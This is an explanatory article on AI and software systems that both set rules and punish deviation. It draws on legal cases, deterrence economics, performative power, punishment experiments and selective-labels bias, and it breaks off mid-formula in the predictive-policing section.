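# AI systems that both make decisions and punish people who deviate from them

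## What it means for one system to decide and to enforce

Combined control means that one system both makes a decision and applies the sanction for deviating from it. A decision here is a rule, threshold or outcome that the decision-maker sets and expects others to follow. A sanction is a loss imposed for departing from it, such as a fine, removal from a service or lower visibility in search results. An online marketplace has combined control over its sellers if it caps their prices, hides the listings of anyone who charges more and answers to nobody else for doing so. A welfare agency has combined control over claimants if its software calculates a debt and deducts the money from their next payment, and no outsider can stop or undo the deduction.

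Guilds and factory owners wrote rules and punished people for breaking them long before computers existed. Software can watch every transaction and penalise a breach without a clerk or a bailiff having to act. Such systems are now used in online retail, social media, welfare, the workplace and political repression. The issue has become more pressing as companies build AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, using tools such as accounts, payments or code. Some agents can suspend, block, fine or expel people. Critics worry about wrongful sanctions, which fall on people who broke no rule, and about entrenchment, in which whoever holds control becomes harder to remove or correct. Defenders usually argue that a hearing before every sanction would be impractical, for example when an email service blocks junk mail.

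### Five functions and two tests

Enforcing a rule involves five functions: setting the rule, detecting a possible breach, judging whether it was one, applying the sanction, and reviewing the case afterwards, with the power to undo the result. A different person or machine can perform each function.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) divides governing into three stages: choosing an institution's norms, putting them into practice and enforcing them. It is useful to divide enforcement further into detection, judgment and sanctioning, because most safeguards apply at that stage. A radar reading of 71 km/h is a detection. Deciding whether the driver was at fault is a judgment, and the result may be different if the car was an ambulance or carried a stolen number plate. Different parties can also do the judging and the sanctioning. A judge can order a debtor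 to pay, but a bank or a bailiff usually holds the enforcement lever, the technical or legal ability to impose the sanction.

Some control involves no sanction. In Meta's virtual world Horizons, software prevents groping by keeping a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar. Lazar calls this pre-emptive governance and argues that it needs justifying as much as punishment does, since somebody still chose what to make impossible. Combined control covers only rules that people can break and be punished for breaking.

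Two tests identify a single system that both decides and enforces. The first is whether deciding and enforcing serve the same objective. A pricing team and an appeals team can work in separate buildings and still be responsible for the same revenue figure, so an organisation chart is not enough to answer this. If the system is an optimizer, meaning that it adjusts its actions to raise a score or reach a goal, the test is whether the sanctions help raise the same score that guides its choice of rule.

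The second test is whether anyone outside that objective can refuse to carry out the sanction or reverse it later. Reversal counts as independent review when it comes from a person or body the decision-maker does not control. This test is hard to apply to Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel the company created to rule on its moderation decisions. Lazar finds the Board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but denies that it has authority to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally. The Board may well be independent in the cases it hears, but it provides no independent review for users whose cases never reach it.

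A system has combined control when its functions serve one objective and no outsider can refuse or reverse the sanction. Both conditions come in degrees, and timing matters to the second because a reversal does little to help a seller who has already gone bankrupt.

### The tests applied

In five familiar cases the functions fall to these parties:

| Case | Sets the rule | Detects | Judges | Applies the sanction | Reviews |
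|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed camera | Legislature | Camera | Police or traffic authority | The same authority, at the legal rate | A court |
| Spam filter | Email provider | Filter | Filter | Filter | The recipient, if there is a junk folder |
| Smart contract on a car lease | Lender, with the driver's agreement | Code | Code | Code | A court, after the event |
| Football referee | International Football Association Board | Referee and assistants | Referee | Referee | A league panel, for some cards |
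| Marketplace with price limits | Marketplace | Marketplace | Marketplace | Marketplace | Marketplace, unless a court or regulator steps in |

The speed camera is among the systems that least combine deciding and enforcing, though it looks the most mechanical of the five. The legislature chose the limit and the fine, and a driver who disputes the ticket can go to court. In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford (2020) accepts the use of AI for this sort of sensing, such as working out how fast a car is going or whether it stopped at a junction. He wants humans to decide whether the driver warrants suspicion and to do everything else that involves setting or enforcing policy. The camera system would combine the two roles more if a city let the contractor that runs it choose how far over the limit a driver can go before getting a ticket, and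 keep a share of each fine. The contractor would then profit from its own readings, and the court would be the driver's only protection.

A spam filter comes close to combined control only when it blocks messages before delivery. The email provider sets the standard for junk, and its filter detects, judges and sanctions in a fraction of a second. If a message goes to a junk folder, the recipient, who doesn't work for the provider, can review and retrieve it. If the provider's server instead uses the same classification to reject the message, the recipient never learns that it existed, and the sender has to appeal to the provider.

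A smart contract is code that carries out its own terms. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives the example of a car lease under which the car stops working if the driver misses a payment, and starts again when payments resume. Older debt collection was unreliable and depended on people who might hesitate, whereas the smart contract needs no one's agreement to disable the car. A court may award damages months later, but the driver has already missed work, so in the short run the lender has combined control over the decision and its enforcement. In one unusual variant, the code sits on a blockchain and even the lender cannot alter it. This makes the sanction still harder for outsiders to stop and exposes the driver to a rigid rule, but it also prevents the lender from changing the rule to its own advantage.

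A football referee detects, judges and punishes within seconds, and the match result stands even if a panel later cancels a suspension. Most people accept this because the arrangement passes the first test. The International Football Association Board writes the laws of the game, the league appoints the referee, and the referee earns the same fee whoever wins. Most people would not accept the same powers if the home club hired the referee and paid a bonus when it won.

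Only the marketplace clearly meets both tests. It sets the price ceiling, monitors prices, decides who has exceeded the ceiling, hides or removes those sellers and hears their complaints, all to serve its own business. Amazon's price limits are the best-known example. The marketplace can reply that sellers agreed to its terms and that low prices are good for shoppers. Both points may be true, but they concern whether the rule is a good one. Lazar separates that question from two others that any exercise of power raises: whether it follows a fair procedure, and whether the people exercising it have the right to do so.

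### How it differs from monopoly and from automated decisions

Combined control depends on whether the same system decides and enforces, while monopoly depends on people's outside option, which is what they can still do after leaving a system or being thrown out of it. Either can exist without the other. English water companies are local monopolies, but a regulator limits their prices, and since 1999 the law has forbidden them to cut off households that don't pay. The owner of a small hobby forum has total power to make rules and ban people, but those people can easily find another forum. The two conditions compound each other because a poor outside option makes every sanction more severe, which is why the marketplace case worries people more than the forum.

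Automating a decision is also different from combining it with enforcement. Some American judges consult a statistical model before they grant bail. Lazar classes such tools as analysis in support of a human decision. The model may be biased or wrong, but the defendant stays in jail only if a judge orders it, and the judge can refuse. A factory foreman with a rulebook and the power to dock wages has combined control without using a computer.

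Adding a person to the process doesn't always restore the separation. Ford argues that someone who merely approves a machine's recommendations will tend to accept them, since the machine seems right most of the time and can be blamed when it isn't. The second test must therefore be whether the person sometimes refuses and can do so without serious consequences for themselves, since merely having the option to refuse proves little.

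Automating the sanction can make punishment more likely, which automating the decision alone does not do. Lazar observes that a more likely penalty weighs more in people's choices, just as a more severe one does. A lender who disables every car on the first missed payment therefore gains power over drivers without changing the lease.

### Nobody should judge their own case

The argument for keeping these functions apart begins with an old legal maxim that no one may be both judge and party in the same case. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied it against the officers of London's College of Physicians, which had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence and stood to keep half of such fines. James Madison justified the maxim in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) by arguing that a person's interest biases their judgment and may corrupt their integrity. If he was right,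 someone who gains from a guilty verdict will reach one too often, possibly without noticing.

Modern governments routinely let the same officials investigate and judge. The leading American authority is the US Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin law allowed a board of practising physicians to investigate colleagues, reprimand them and temporarily suspend their licences. In 1973 the board investigated Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee, at a closed hearing that his lawyer could attend but not cross-examine witnesses at. It then announced a second, adversarial hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence on charges of practising under another name, letting an unlicensed doctor operate and splitting fees. A federal trial court blocked that hearing on the ground that the board was not an independent decision-maker.

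The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It presumed that officials are honest and required a challenger to show that, given what we know of human psychology, the combination carried too great a risk of prejudgment. The Court compared the board's members to ordinary judges, who find probable cause when they sign an arrest warrant but may still preside at the trial and acquit. Board members could likewise change their minds after hearing the other side.

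The ruling's limits matter more here than what it permits. The justices repeated that a decision-maker is unacceptable if they have money at stake in the outcome or have suffered personal abuse from the party on trial. A court could also still find, on special facts, that the risk of unfairness is too high. In a footnote, the justices added that where the law requires review of a decision, someone other than the person who made it must do the review. That rule did not apply to the Wisconsin board because the board never reviewed its own decisions.

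By the two tests, the board had much less than combined control. The legislature had written the statute, although its ban on "conduct unbecoming" a doctor left the board plenty of room for interpretation. The board could suspend a doctor for up to three months, and no more than twice in a row. State law provided for review of each suspension, and permanently revoking a licence required a separate legal action. *Withrow* therefore lets one body detect, judge and impose a short sanction under a rule that another body wrote, subject to outside review. It is weak support for a system that performs all five functions itself. The presumption of honesty also applies poorly to software, because the justices trusted people to reconsider on fuller evidence, whereas a model that scores the same account twice on the same data will usually return the same answer.

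Some lawyers doubt that *Withrow* is secure even for human agencies. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not hear a death-penalty case in which he had, as district attorney, approved seeking that penalty. The law review article *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that the ruling raises a substantial question about agencies that act as both accuser and judge, even though it did not mention them.

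### Divided powers

The second premise concerns institutions rather than individuals. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that there is no liberty where the power of judging is joined to the power of making or executing the law. Madison, in *Federalist* No. 47 (1788), called having all three powers in the same hands the very definition of tyranny. The reasoning is that people who will judge cases under their own rule can write it loosely and pick their targets later, while those who leave the judging to others have to write a rule that binds their friends as well as their enemies.

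Parliamentary government is the obvious counterexample. In Britain the cabinet sits in Parliament, usually commands a majority there and gets most of its bills passed. Until 2009 the country's highest court was a committee of the House of Lords, one of the two chambers that make the law. Few people would call this arrangement tyranny. Madison partly anticipated the point, because he read Montesquieu as objecting only when whoever holds all of one power also holds all of another. Parliamentary systems mainly combine lawmaking and administration. Judges remain hard to dismiss, and Parliament or the voters can remove the cabinet. The counterexample shows that each function does not need its own institution, but it does not refute the narrower claim, the second test, that someone outside the system must be able to reverse a punishment.

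American law moved towards that narrower claim in the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). The commission (SEC) polices American financial markets. In 2010 Congress widened its power to impose fines through its own hearings, so it no longer had to sue in federal court to fine someone like George Jarkesy, who raised about $24 million for two investment funds. The SEC's commissioners approved fraud charges against him in 2013, and its enforcement division prosecuted the case. A judge employed by the agency ruled against Jarkesy on every charge. The commissioners who heard his appeal largely agreed, fined him $300,000 and banned him from the industry. A federal court could then review the order, but it had to accept the agency's findings of fact if the record sufficiently supported them.

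In SEC v. Jarkesy, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a defendant whom the SEC wants to fine for fraud has a right to a jury trial in federal court. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that concentrating the roles of prosecutor, judge and jury in the executive branch was the opposite of the separation of powers. In a concurring opinion, Justice Gorsuch cited a study in which the SEC won about 90 per cent of its contested in-house cases and 69 per cent of those in court. The gap suggests that the agency had an advantage in-house, but some of it may reflect which cases the agency chose to bring there. Gorsuch also cited a fact that is harder to explain away: while Jarkesy's appeal was pending before the commissioners, enforcement staff opened confidential memos about it written by the commissioners' own advisers.

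*Jarkesy* restricts less than its language suggests. It rests on the right to a jury, and it leaves agencies free to decide some subjects without one, including tax collection, immigration and public benefits, where governments use a great deal of automated enforcement. Even conservative judges have struggled to say what principle underlies the decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026). Constitutional limits of this kind also bind only governments, so a seller expelled from a marketplace cannot invoke them. *Withrow* and *Jarkesy* are still useful to companies as examples of where separation matters.

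The difference between deciding and enforcing is clearer in a later case. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. The FCC can investigate, judge and set a penalty, but it cannot enforce the penalty itself. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress, explains why the Supreme Court upheld this procedure by eight votes to one after striking down the SEC's. The SEC could collect its penalties at once, for instance by garnishing wages, but an FCC order is not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins a fresh jury trial. Until then, no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) quotes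 the Court's opinion that, at this trial, it is "as if the Commission never found any facts at all."

The carriers had replied that most companies would pay anyway, because no company wants to openly defy its principal regulator, but this did not persuade the Court. The point has more weight outside constitutional law, because people who depend on a decision-maker for their living may not use a right of review even when it is a sound one.

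### Separation of duties and its price

The third premise comes from bookkeeping and does not depend on a theory of liberty. Accountants practise separation of duties, which means that the clerk who approves a supplier's invoice should not also sign the cheque. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson applied the practice to computer security, with the rule that whoever certifies a type of transaction may not also execute it. Part of the benefit is that fewer errors get through. Suppose each of two checkers misses one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same bad payment only one time in a hundred. That rate rises towards one in ten if the second checker works from the first one's notes or both fear the same manager, and the separation gives no protection if the two collude.

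This premise transfers best to software because it applies to honest error as well as bad motives. It also explains why two programs that share training data and a target may give much less protection than we might expect from two programs.

The objection to separating these roles is that it can be impractical. A shop with one employee cannot divide the bookkeeping between two people. In 1971 the Supreme Court let the same Social Security examiner gather the facts and decide the claim, because forbidding this would bring down too many procedures that worked well, a passage it later repeated in *Withrow*. Justice Sotomayor warned in her *Jarkesy* dissent that the ruling put more than 200 penalty statutes in doubt. After the FCC decision, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) predicted that carriers would stop paying and wait for lawsuits that the agency lacks the resources to bring.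 The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, noting that litigation and bad publicity also cost companies money and that some commentators expect only a small rise in the Justice Department's workload.

Having one body handle the whole process doesn't guarantee speed either. Jarkesy's case took about seven years to go from charge to final order, all within the SEC. Still, some harms require action before a hearing, as when a bank sees a thief emptying an account and has to freeze it. The harm from waiting is a reason to let one body act first in such cases, but a much weaker reason to let it make the final decision. The Wisconsin statute let the medical board suspend a doctor quickly but made the suspension expire, while the FCC's procedure delays the penalty until a jury has heard the case. Which order is better depends on whether delay or a wrongful sanction would do more damage.

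## How the power to punish becomes the power to steer

A platform that can punish its sellers may rarely need to, because the threat alone changes what most of them do. The threat is stronger when a seller has more to lose, and obeying the platform can increase how much a seller has to lose.

### The deterrence condition

Someone who is tempted to break a rule can compare the likely gain with the risk. They comply when

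gain from deviating < chance of detection × loss if caught.

The condition comes from the economics of crime, a field that began with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. The condition assumes that people know the odds and care only about the average result. A seller who fears ruin will comply at a lower risk than the condition requires, while one who likes to gamble will comply only at a higher risk.

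Lawsuits over Amazon's price limits provide real evidence of such threats, but invented numbers make the arithmetic clearer. Suppose a seller makes a weekly profit of 1,000 on a platform and 100 on her own website. The platform forbids sellers to charge less elsewhere, but she could make another 60 a week by cutting her website prices. If the platform catches her, it hides her listings for a week, and she loses 97 per cent of that week's platform profit, or 970. She will therefore comply if she thinks the chance of being caught is higher than about 6.2 per cent (60 divided by 970). The platform can deter her by checking one seller in sixteen each week.

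An operator with a severe sanction needs very little monitoring, because a longer sanction can take the place of more checks. If the platform hid her listings for ten weeks, she would lose 9,700, and a roughly 0.6 per cent chance of that loss would deter her from a week of discounts.

Wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence. If the platform punishes some obedient sellers by mistake, obeying reduces the risk of punishment but doesn't remove it. With a 2 per cent weekly chance of a wrongful sanction, the chance of punishing an actual discounter has to exceed 8.2 per cent before the seller complies. An operator whose records don't show its mistakes may not notice that careless enforcement is weakening its own rule.

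### From compliance to dependence

Suppose this seller and others like her comply. Shoppers no longer find lower prices on sellers' own websites, so more of them buy everything on the platform. A year later she earns 1,050 a week there and 50 on her website. Because the website has fewer visitors, discounting on it would now bring in only 30.

| | At the start | After a year of compliance |
|---|---|---|
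| Weekly profit on the platform | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Weekly profit elsewhere | 100 | 50 |
| Weekly gain from discounting elsewhere | 60 | 30 |
| Loss if caught | 970 | 1,018.50 |
| Chance of detection that deters | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary profit left during a sanction | 130 | 81.50 |

This is a feedback loop, a process whose results alter the conditions that produced them. Compliance moves customers to the platform, which increases the loss from the next sanction and reduces the gain from the next deviation, so compliance becomes more likely. Most of the change in this example comes from the smaller gain from deviating. If only the loss had grown, the platform would still need to catch 5.9 per cent of violations.

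The seller's total profit is 1,100 a week in both columns, so nothing in her accounts would alarm her, but her outside option has got worse. If she needs 100 a week to pay her rent, she could have waited out the first sanction however long it lasted, but not the second. The platform can now halve the number of sellers it checks, or keep checking one in sixteen and add a second rule that costs her about 33 a week, such as an obligation to buy its delivery service.

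An optimizer that experiments with rules to raise the platform's revenue could create this loop without anyone planning it, much as some pricing programs learn to punish rivals without being instructed to. The loop depends on shoppers moving to the platform once prices are equal. If they keep buying from the sellers' websites, a seller who complies gives up her discounts but doesn't become more dependent on the platform.

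### What stops the loop

A rival platform is the most obvious limit on this power. Suppose one opens with lower fees, and the seller soon earns 550 a week on each platform. The old platform can now take at most about 534 from her, while discounting on the new one, which is busy, might bring in 150. To deter her from discounting, the old platform would have to catch her 28 per cent of the time. But a rule against lower prices elsewhere also makes such a rival harder to start, because new platforms usually attract shoppers with lower prices, and sellers who are afraid of the old platform will not offer them.

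The threat also fails if the gain from deviating is large enough. If a celebrity's recommendation made a week of website discounts worth 1,200, the seller would offer them even if she were certain to lose 970.

Sellers can protect one another from human enforcers by acting together. Suppose 1,000 sellers start discounting in the same week and the platform's staff can process only 50 cases. Each seller then has a 5 per cent chance of punishment, which is too low to deter her. Software that can process all 1,000 cases at once removes this protection. The sellers' remaining protection is that the platform needs goods to sell. It loses little by hiding one shop, because shoppers buy from another, but if it hides 1,000, shoppers may have nothing to buy. Joint action is still hard to start, since each seller would prefer the others to take the risk.

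The platform can also weaken its own threat by setting its fees too high, because it cannot threaten to take profit that it has already collected. If it raised its fees until the seller kept only 200 of her 1,050, a sanction could cost her no more than 194, and the platform would have to catch more than 15 per cent of violations to deter her.

### Measuring the power to steer

The example so far covers one seller and one rule. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure for a whole population. Performative power is how far an operator can change participants' behaviour by changing its algorithm:

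$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

*U* is the set of participants. For each participant *u*, *z*(*u*) describes their present behaviour, and *z* with the subscript *f* describes what they would do if the firm took action *f*. The distance between the two is how much *u*'s behaviour would change. The formula averages this distance over chance and over all participants. *F* is the set of actions open to the firm, and the supremum (sup) is the largest average change any of them can produce.

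Four hypothetical sellers charge 17, 18, 20 and 20 on their own websites for an item that costs 20 on the platform. A polite request from the platform would persuade one of them to raise the price by 1, an average change of 0.25. A threat to hide anyone who charges less elsewhere would bring all four to 20, an average change of 1.25. If the platform had only these two options, its performative power over prices would be 1.25, compared with 0.25 if it could only make the request.

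An enforcement lever can therefore increase performative power by adding actions to *F*. Adding actions can never lower the maximum, but it won't raise it if the operator could already move people as far by other means, such as changing its search rankings. A court that can block the threat removes actions from *F*, which can reduce performative power. Sellers who already obey still count towards the total if the firm could withdraw the threat and they would then lower their prices.

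Hardt and colleagues designed the measure for competition authorities, which often struggle to say where a digital market begins and ends. Investigators need to know only how people respond to what the firm does, and the effect of a single action gives a minimum value for the measure. For example, an earlier study of search advertising estimated that moving an advert from the second slot to the first brought 4.8 more clicks per 1,000 showings, a 21 per cent increase on the roughly 23 it received in the second slot. That calculation assumes that the adverts one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on. Applying it to sellers would take more care, because when a platform hides one shop, that shop's customers go to its competitors.

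An operator with this power can profit by steering people, which others can't do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish steering from learning. A video platform learns when it discovers what its viewers like, and steers when it pushes them, or the people who make the videos, towards habits that are easier to predict and to sell. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can improve a firm's predictions by at most four times its performative power, multiplied by a constant for how sensitive its errors are to changes in the data. A firm with little power therefore gains little from steering and does best to take people as they are.

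To explain where the power comes from, Hardt and colleagues model a firm that accepts or rejects participants, who can change themselves at some cost to win acceptance. On a marketplace, acceptance could mean staying visible in search results. A participant will spend no more on changing than the surplus, which is the value of acceptance minus the value of the outside option. For a monopolist this gives the limit

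$$P \le 2L\,\Delta\gamma$$

where Δγ is the surplus and *L* is the largest change in behaviour that one unit of cost can buy. The factor of two arises because participants may already have moved as far as they can afford in one direction, and a new rule could pull them equally far in the other. If the outside option is as good as acceptance, the surplus is zero and even a monopolist has no power. The model resembles the deterrence condition with certain detection, since the firm sees every participant's data.

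A monopolist reaches the full limit only if it can tailor its rule to each participant. Suppose three sellers would give up at most 300, 600 and 900 a week to stay visible. If the platform must set one rule for all, it does best with a rule that costs each seller 600. The first seller refuses, and the other two comply and give up 1,200 in total. With separate rules, the platform would extract 1,800. Sellers on different terms would also find it harder to organise, because they would have no common complaint.

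In the simplest version of the model, a firm that steers sets a higher standard for acceptance than a firm that only learns, and the difference is exactly the surplus. Some participants then spend everything that acceptance was worth to them.

Competition can eliminate this power. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, performative power falls to zero in equilibrium, because participants who dislike one firm's rule go to the other. Bertrand competition is a similar, long-known result about prices. The result for performative power requires that participants lose nothing by switching and that neither firm adopts a rule that loses it money. Sellers who would leave years of customer reviews behind do lose something by switching, and a platform that forbids them to charge less elsewhere makes its rivals even poorer substitutes. Hardt and colleagues also find that colluding firms regain the power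 of a monopoly. Competing platforms that all relied on the same blacklist might have much the same power over anyone on it.

Hardt and colleagues stress that having power is different from doing harm. A platform that persuaded every food seller to list allergens would score highly on the measure and do a lot of good. They suggest using the measure to find markets that deserve a closer look, and arguing separately about whether the firm's influence hurts anyone.

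### Why punishment can hold up almost any rule

The threat of punishment works much the same way whether a rule is good or bad. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, reached a broader form of this conclusion in 1992. They were trying to explain why people in large groups cooperate when each could do better by sharing the benefits without contributing (free riding).

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes a model in which group members give up some of their own resources to punish free riders, who then start to contribute. Punishing is worthwhile only if the punisher's share of the benefits from the extra cooperation exceeds what they gave up. Even then, other members can contribute to the group but leave the punishing to someone else. These second-order free riders get the same benefits while giving up less, so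 punishers never take over completely. The group ends up as a mixture of punishers, cooperators who don't punish and free riders.

In the other model, members also punish anyone who fails to punish. Each member then does best by obeying the rule and helping to enforce it, whatever the rule requires. A group could maintain food sharing or a pointless taboo in the same way, as long as members lose more by breaking the rule than by following it. The result explains how a rule can last once most people enforce it, but not how it became common.

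Krasnow and colleagues doubt that real people punish non-punishers in this way, and their own simulations don't include it. Agents in these simulations punish only some of the time, belong to several overlapping groups, and later cooperate with whoever has punished them. Cooperation then evolves because punishers benefit personally. The simulations can't test whether punishment would also sustain bad rules, because agents can't punish cooperators.

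The burden of punishing may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers lose little when nearly everyone obeys, because there is hardly anyone to punish. In a group of 50 where one person in a hundred slips up and a punisher loses 2 for each punishment, the average loss is only 1 per round. Punishers lose even less by punishing people who failed to punish, because this is needed only after two mistakes in a row. A slight tendency to copy the majority is then enough to keep punishers from giving up.

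*Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* disputes the claim that punishment can stabilise any behaviour. In its model, people may decline to take part, and punishment can enforce only behaviour that makes them better off. This is probably because people leave a group whose rules are worse than staying out. If so, the limit weakens as their alternatives get worse. The seller in the example could have made 160 a week by quitting the platform at the start and discounting on her website. A year later she could make only 80 by leaving, so the platform can impose worse terms before she quits.

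The freedom to stay out also has drawbacks. In the simulations in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, it made cooperation less likely to evolve in small groups. It helped in large groups only when the payoff for staying out fell within a limited range.

### When punishing costs almost nothing

Henrich and Boyd note that many scholars avoided the question of who bears the burden of punishing by assuming that a state does it or that it burdens no one. They object that people cooperated before there were states, and that hurting someone always burdens the punisher at least a little. On a platform, both assumptions are nearly true. The owner does the punishing and collects the benefit, so the problem of second-order free riders disappears, and the software can hide one more seller in a moment. Lazar considers this ability to monitor people and intervene in real time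 the crucial feature of the systems that now connect us.

A rule on such a platform doesn't need many supporters. Boyd and Richerson's groups can keep a bad rule only while enough members are willing to punish people who break it, but a platform's owner can enforce a rule that no seller would pay to defend, and can replace it overnight. The owner loses fees when it hides a seller, but not many if shoppers buy the same item from another seller on the platform.

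When punishing is easy, it can also become excessive. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) ran a game with groups of ten students in California. In each round, students could put up to 50 cents into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Any student could fine every low contributor 10 cents. A student who gave nothing while the others each gave 50 cents earned 40 cents more than by giving 50 cents too, so fines from four students cancelled the advantage. The groups played in series, and each learned from the previous one through written advice or returning players.

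In the last three groups of each series, an average of 4.2 students punished when it cost 1 cent, almost exactly the number needed, and 8.2 did when it was free. The average was 1.0 at a cost of 2 cents and 2.6 at 5 cents. In the experiment that used written advice, students in both 1-cent series earned more than those in the series with free punishment, which Baum and Richerson attribute to excessive fines. They ran only one full series with free punishment, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that even a tiny cost makes people consider whether another fine is necessary.

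Some punishers even profit from punishing. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 people. One player received 20 dollars and could keep it or split it equally with another. A third player could take 5 or 10 dollars from the first, whatever the first had decided. Cooperation became less stable when the third player received a bonus for punishing, probably because people who expect to lose money whether or not they share have little to gain by sharing. Wrongful sanctions weaken the deterrence condition in the same way.

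Punishers may also want something other than better behaviour. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, review evidence that people often punish to get ahead of the target, that they frequently punish cooperators, and that their targets often retaliate. A marketplace that sells its own goods could have the same motive, since it gains from hiding a competing seller whether or not she changes her prices. Fear of retaliation may restrain human punishers, but one hidden seller can do little to retaliate against a platform. Raihani and Bshary suggest that punishment would restore cooperation more effectively if institutions prevented punishers from using it to compete.

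Organising punishment collectively doesn't remove the danger. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, built a model that allows every possible strategy, including punishing people who contribute. In this model, coordinated punishment can emerge without a designer, but in some conditions people who coordinate to punish contributors can undermine cooperation.

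### The case for cheap enforcement

Cheap enforcement also supports cooperation that nearly everyone wants. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, cites two meta-analyses that found introducing punishments or rewards can increase cooperation. Baum and Richerson's groups generally earned less as punishing became more expensive, though free punishment did not always produce the highest earnings. In the experiment with returning players, contributions fell to a fairly low level when each punishment cost 5 cents.

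Most honest sellers would gain if a marketplace could remove counterfeiters within minutes. If each removal took a week of staff time, the marketplace might ignore small frauds, which would take customers from honest sellers. Fast action against fraud is worth keeping even though the same software could enforce a harmful price rule.

Better detection could make enforcement gentler, too. If the platform caught 90 per cent of violations, a loss of 67 would deter the seller from breaking the rule to gain 60. A wrongful sanction would then cost an innocent seller 67 instead of 970. This is probably the best argument for automated enforcement, but it holds only if the operator reduces its penalties as its detection improves. A platform that catches 90 per cent of violations and still takes 97 per cent of a seller's profit is threatening her with almost fifteen times the loss needed to enforce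 this rule. It can use the excess to enforce other rules, including ones that benefit only itself.

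## How an enforcer's own records can hide its mistakes

Wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence, so even a selfish operator has a reason to avoid them, but it may be unable to detect them. If a payment company leaves a suspicious account open and the owner turns out to be a thief, the company soon hears about the theft. If it closes an honest customer's account, the customer makes no more payments there that could prove the suspicion wrong.

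Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when the decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that coined the term, gives the example of bail. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether they would have returned for trial.

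D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers' decisions. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused. But when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there were no repayments to check. D'Amour adds that a bad loan mainly hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. The lender's records therefore mainly reveal the kind of mistake it already had more reason to prevent.

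### Silence and shared error

Suppose a platform bans 1,000 people in a month, and 100 of them broke no rule, so the true error rate is 10 per cent. Only 50 people appeal, all of them wrongly banned. The platform sends the appeals to an automated reviewer built on the same model that issued the bans, which reverses 5, so the error rate in the platform's records is 0.5 per cent. An independent reviewer who recognises 80 per cent of wrongful bans would reverse 40, for a recorded error rate of 4 per cent.

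| The 100 people wrongly banned | Reviewer built on the same model | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Never appealed | 50 | 50 |
| Appealed and lost | 45 | 10 |
| Appealed and won | 5 | 40 |
| Apparent error rate | 0.5% | 4% |

The platform's figure is 9.5 percentage points too low. Of these, 5 points come from the 50 innocent people who never appealed. Shared error accounts for another 3.5 points, from the 35 people whom the independent reviewer would have cleared but the platform's reviewer did not. The remaining 1 point comes from 10 people whom even the independent reviewer would not have cleared.

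More appeals help little if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the original model. If all 100 wrongly banned people appealed and the platform's reviewer still reversed only one ban in ten, the apparent rate would rise to just 1 per cent. With the independent reviewer, it would rise to 8 per cent. If the platform used its own reviewer, it could truthfully announce that it had upheld 90 per cent of challenged bans, which sounds like evidence that it bans the right people.

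In practice, guilty people also appeal, and some win by mistake. Those reversals raise the apparent error rate, so a count of successful appeals doesn't always understate the number of wrongful punishments.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

An enforcer can also distort its records by choosing where to look. Much of the theory comes from research on predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where officers patrol. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol, a leading product, on drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

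In one model, an officer chooses which of two neighbourhoods to patrol each day by drawing a ball from an urn. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in neighbourhood A and each black ball for one in B. The officer puts the ball back and patrols the neighbourhood it stands for. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. A neighbourhood with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, and only a patrol can add to the record.

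Suppose the urn holds *n*<sub>A</sub> red and *n*<sub>B</sub> black balls, and a visit finds a crime with probability λ<sub>A</sub> in A and λ<sub>B</sub> in B. The chance that the next new ball is red is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

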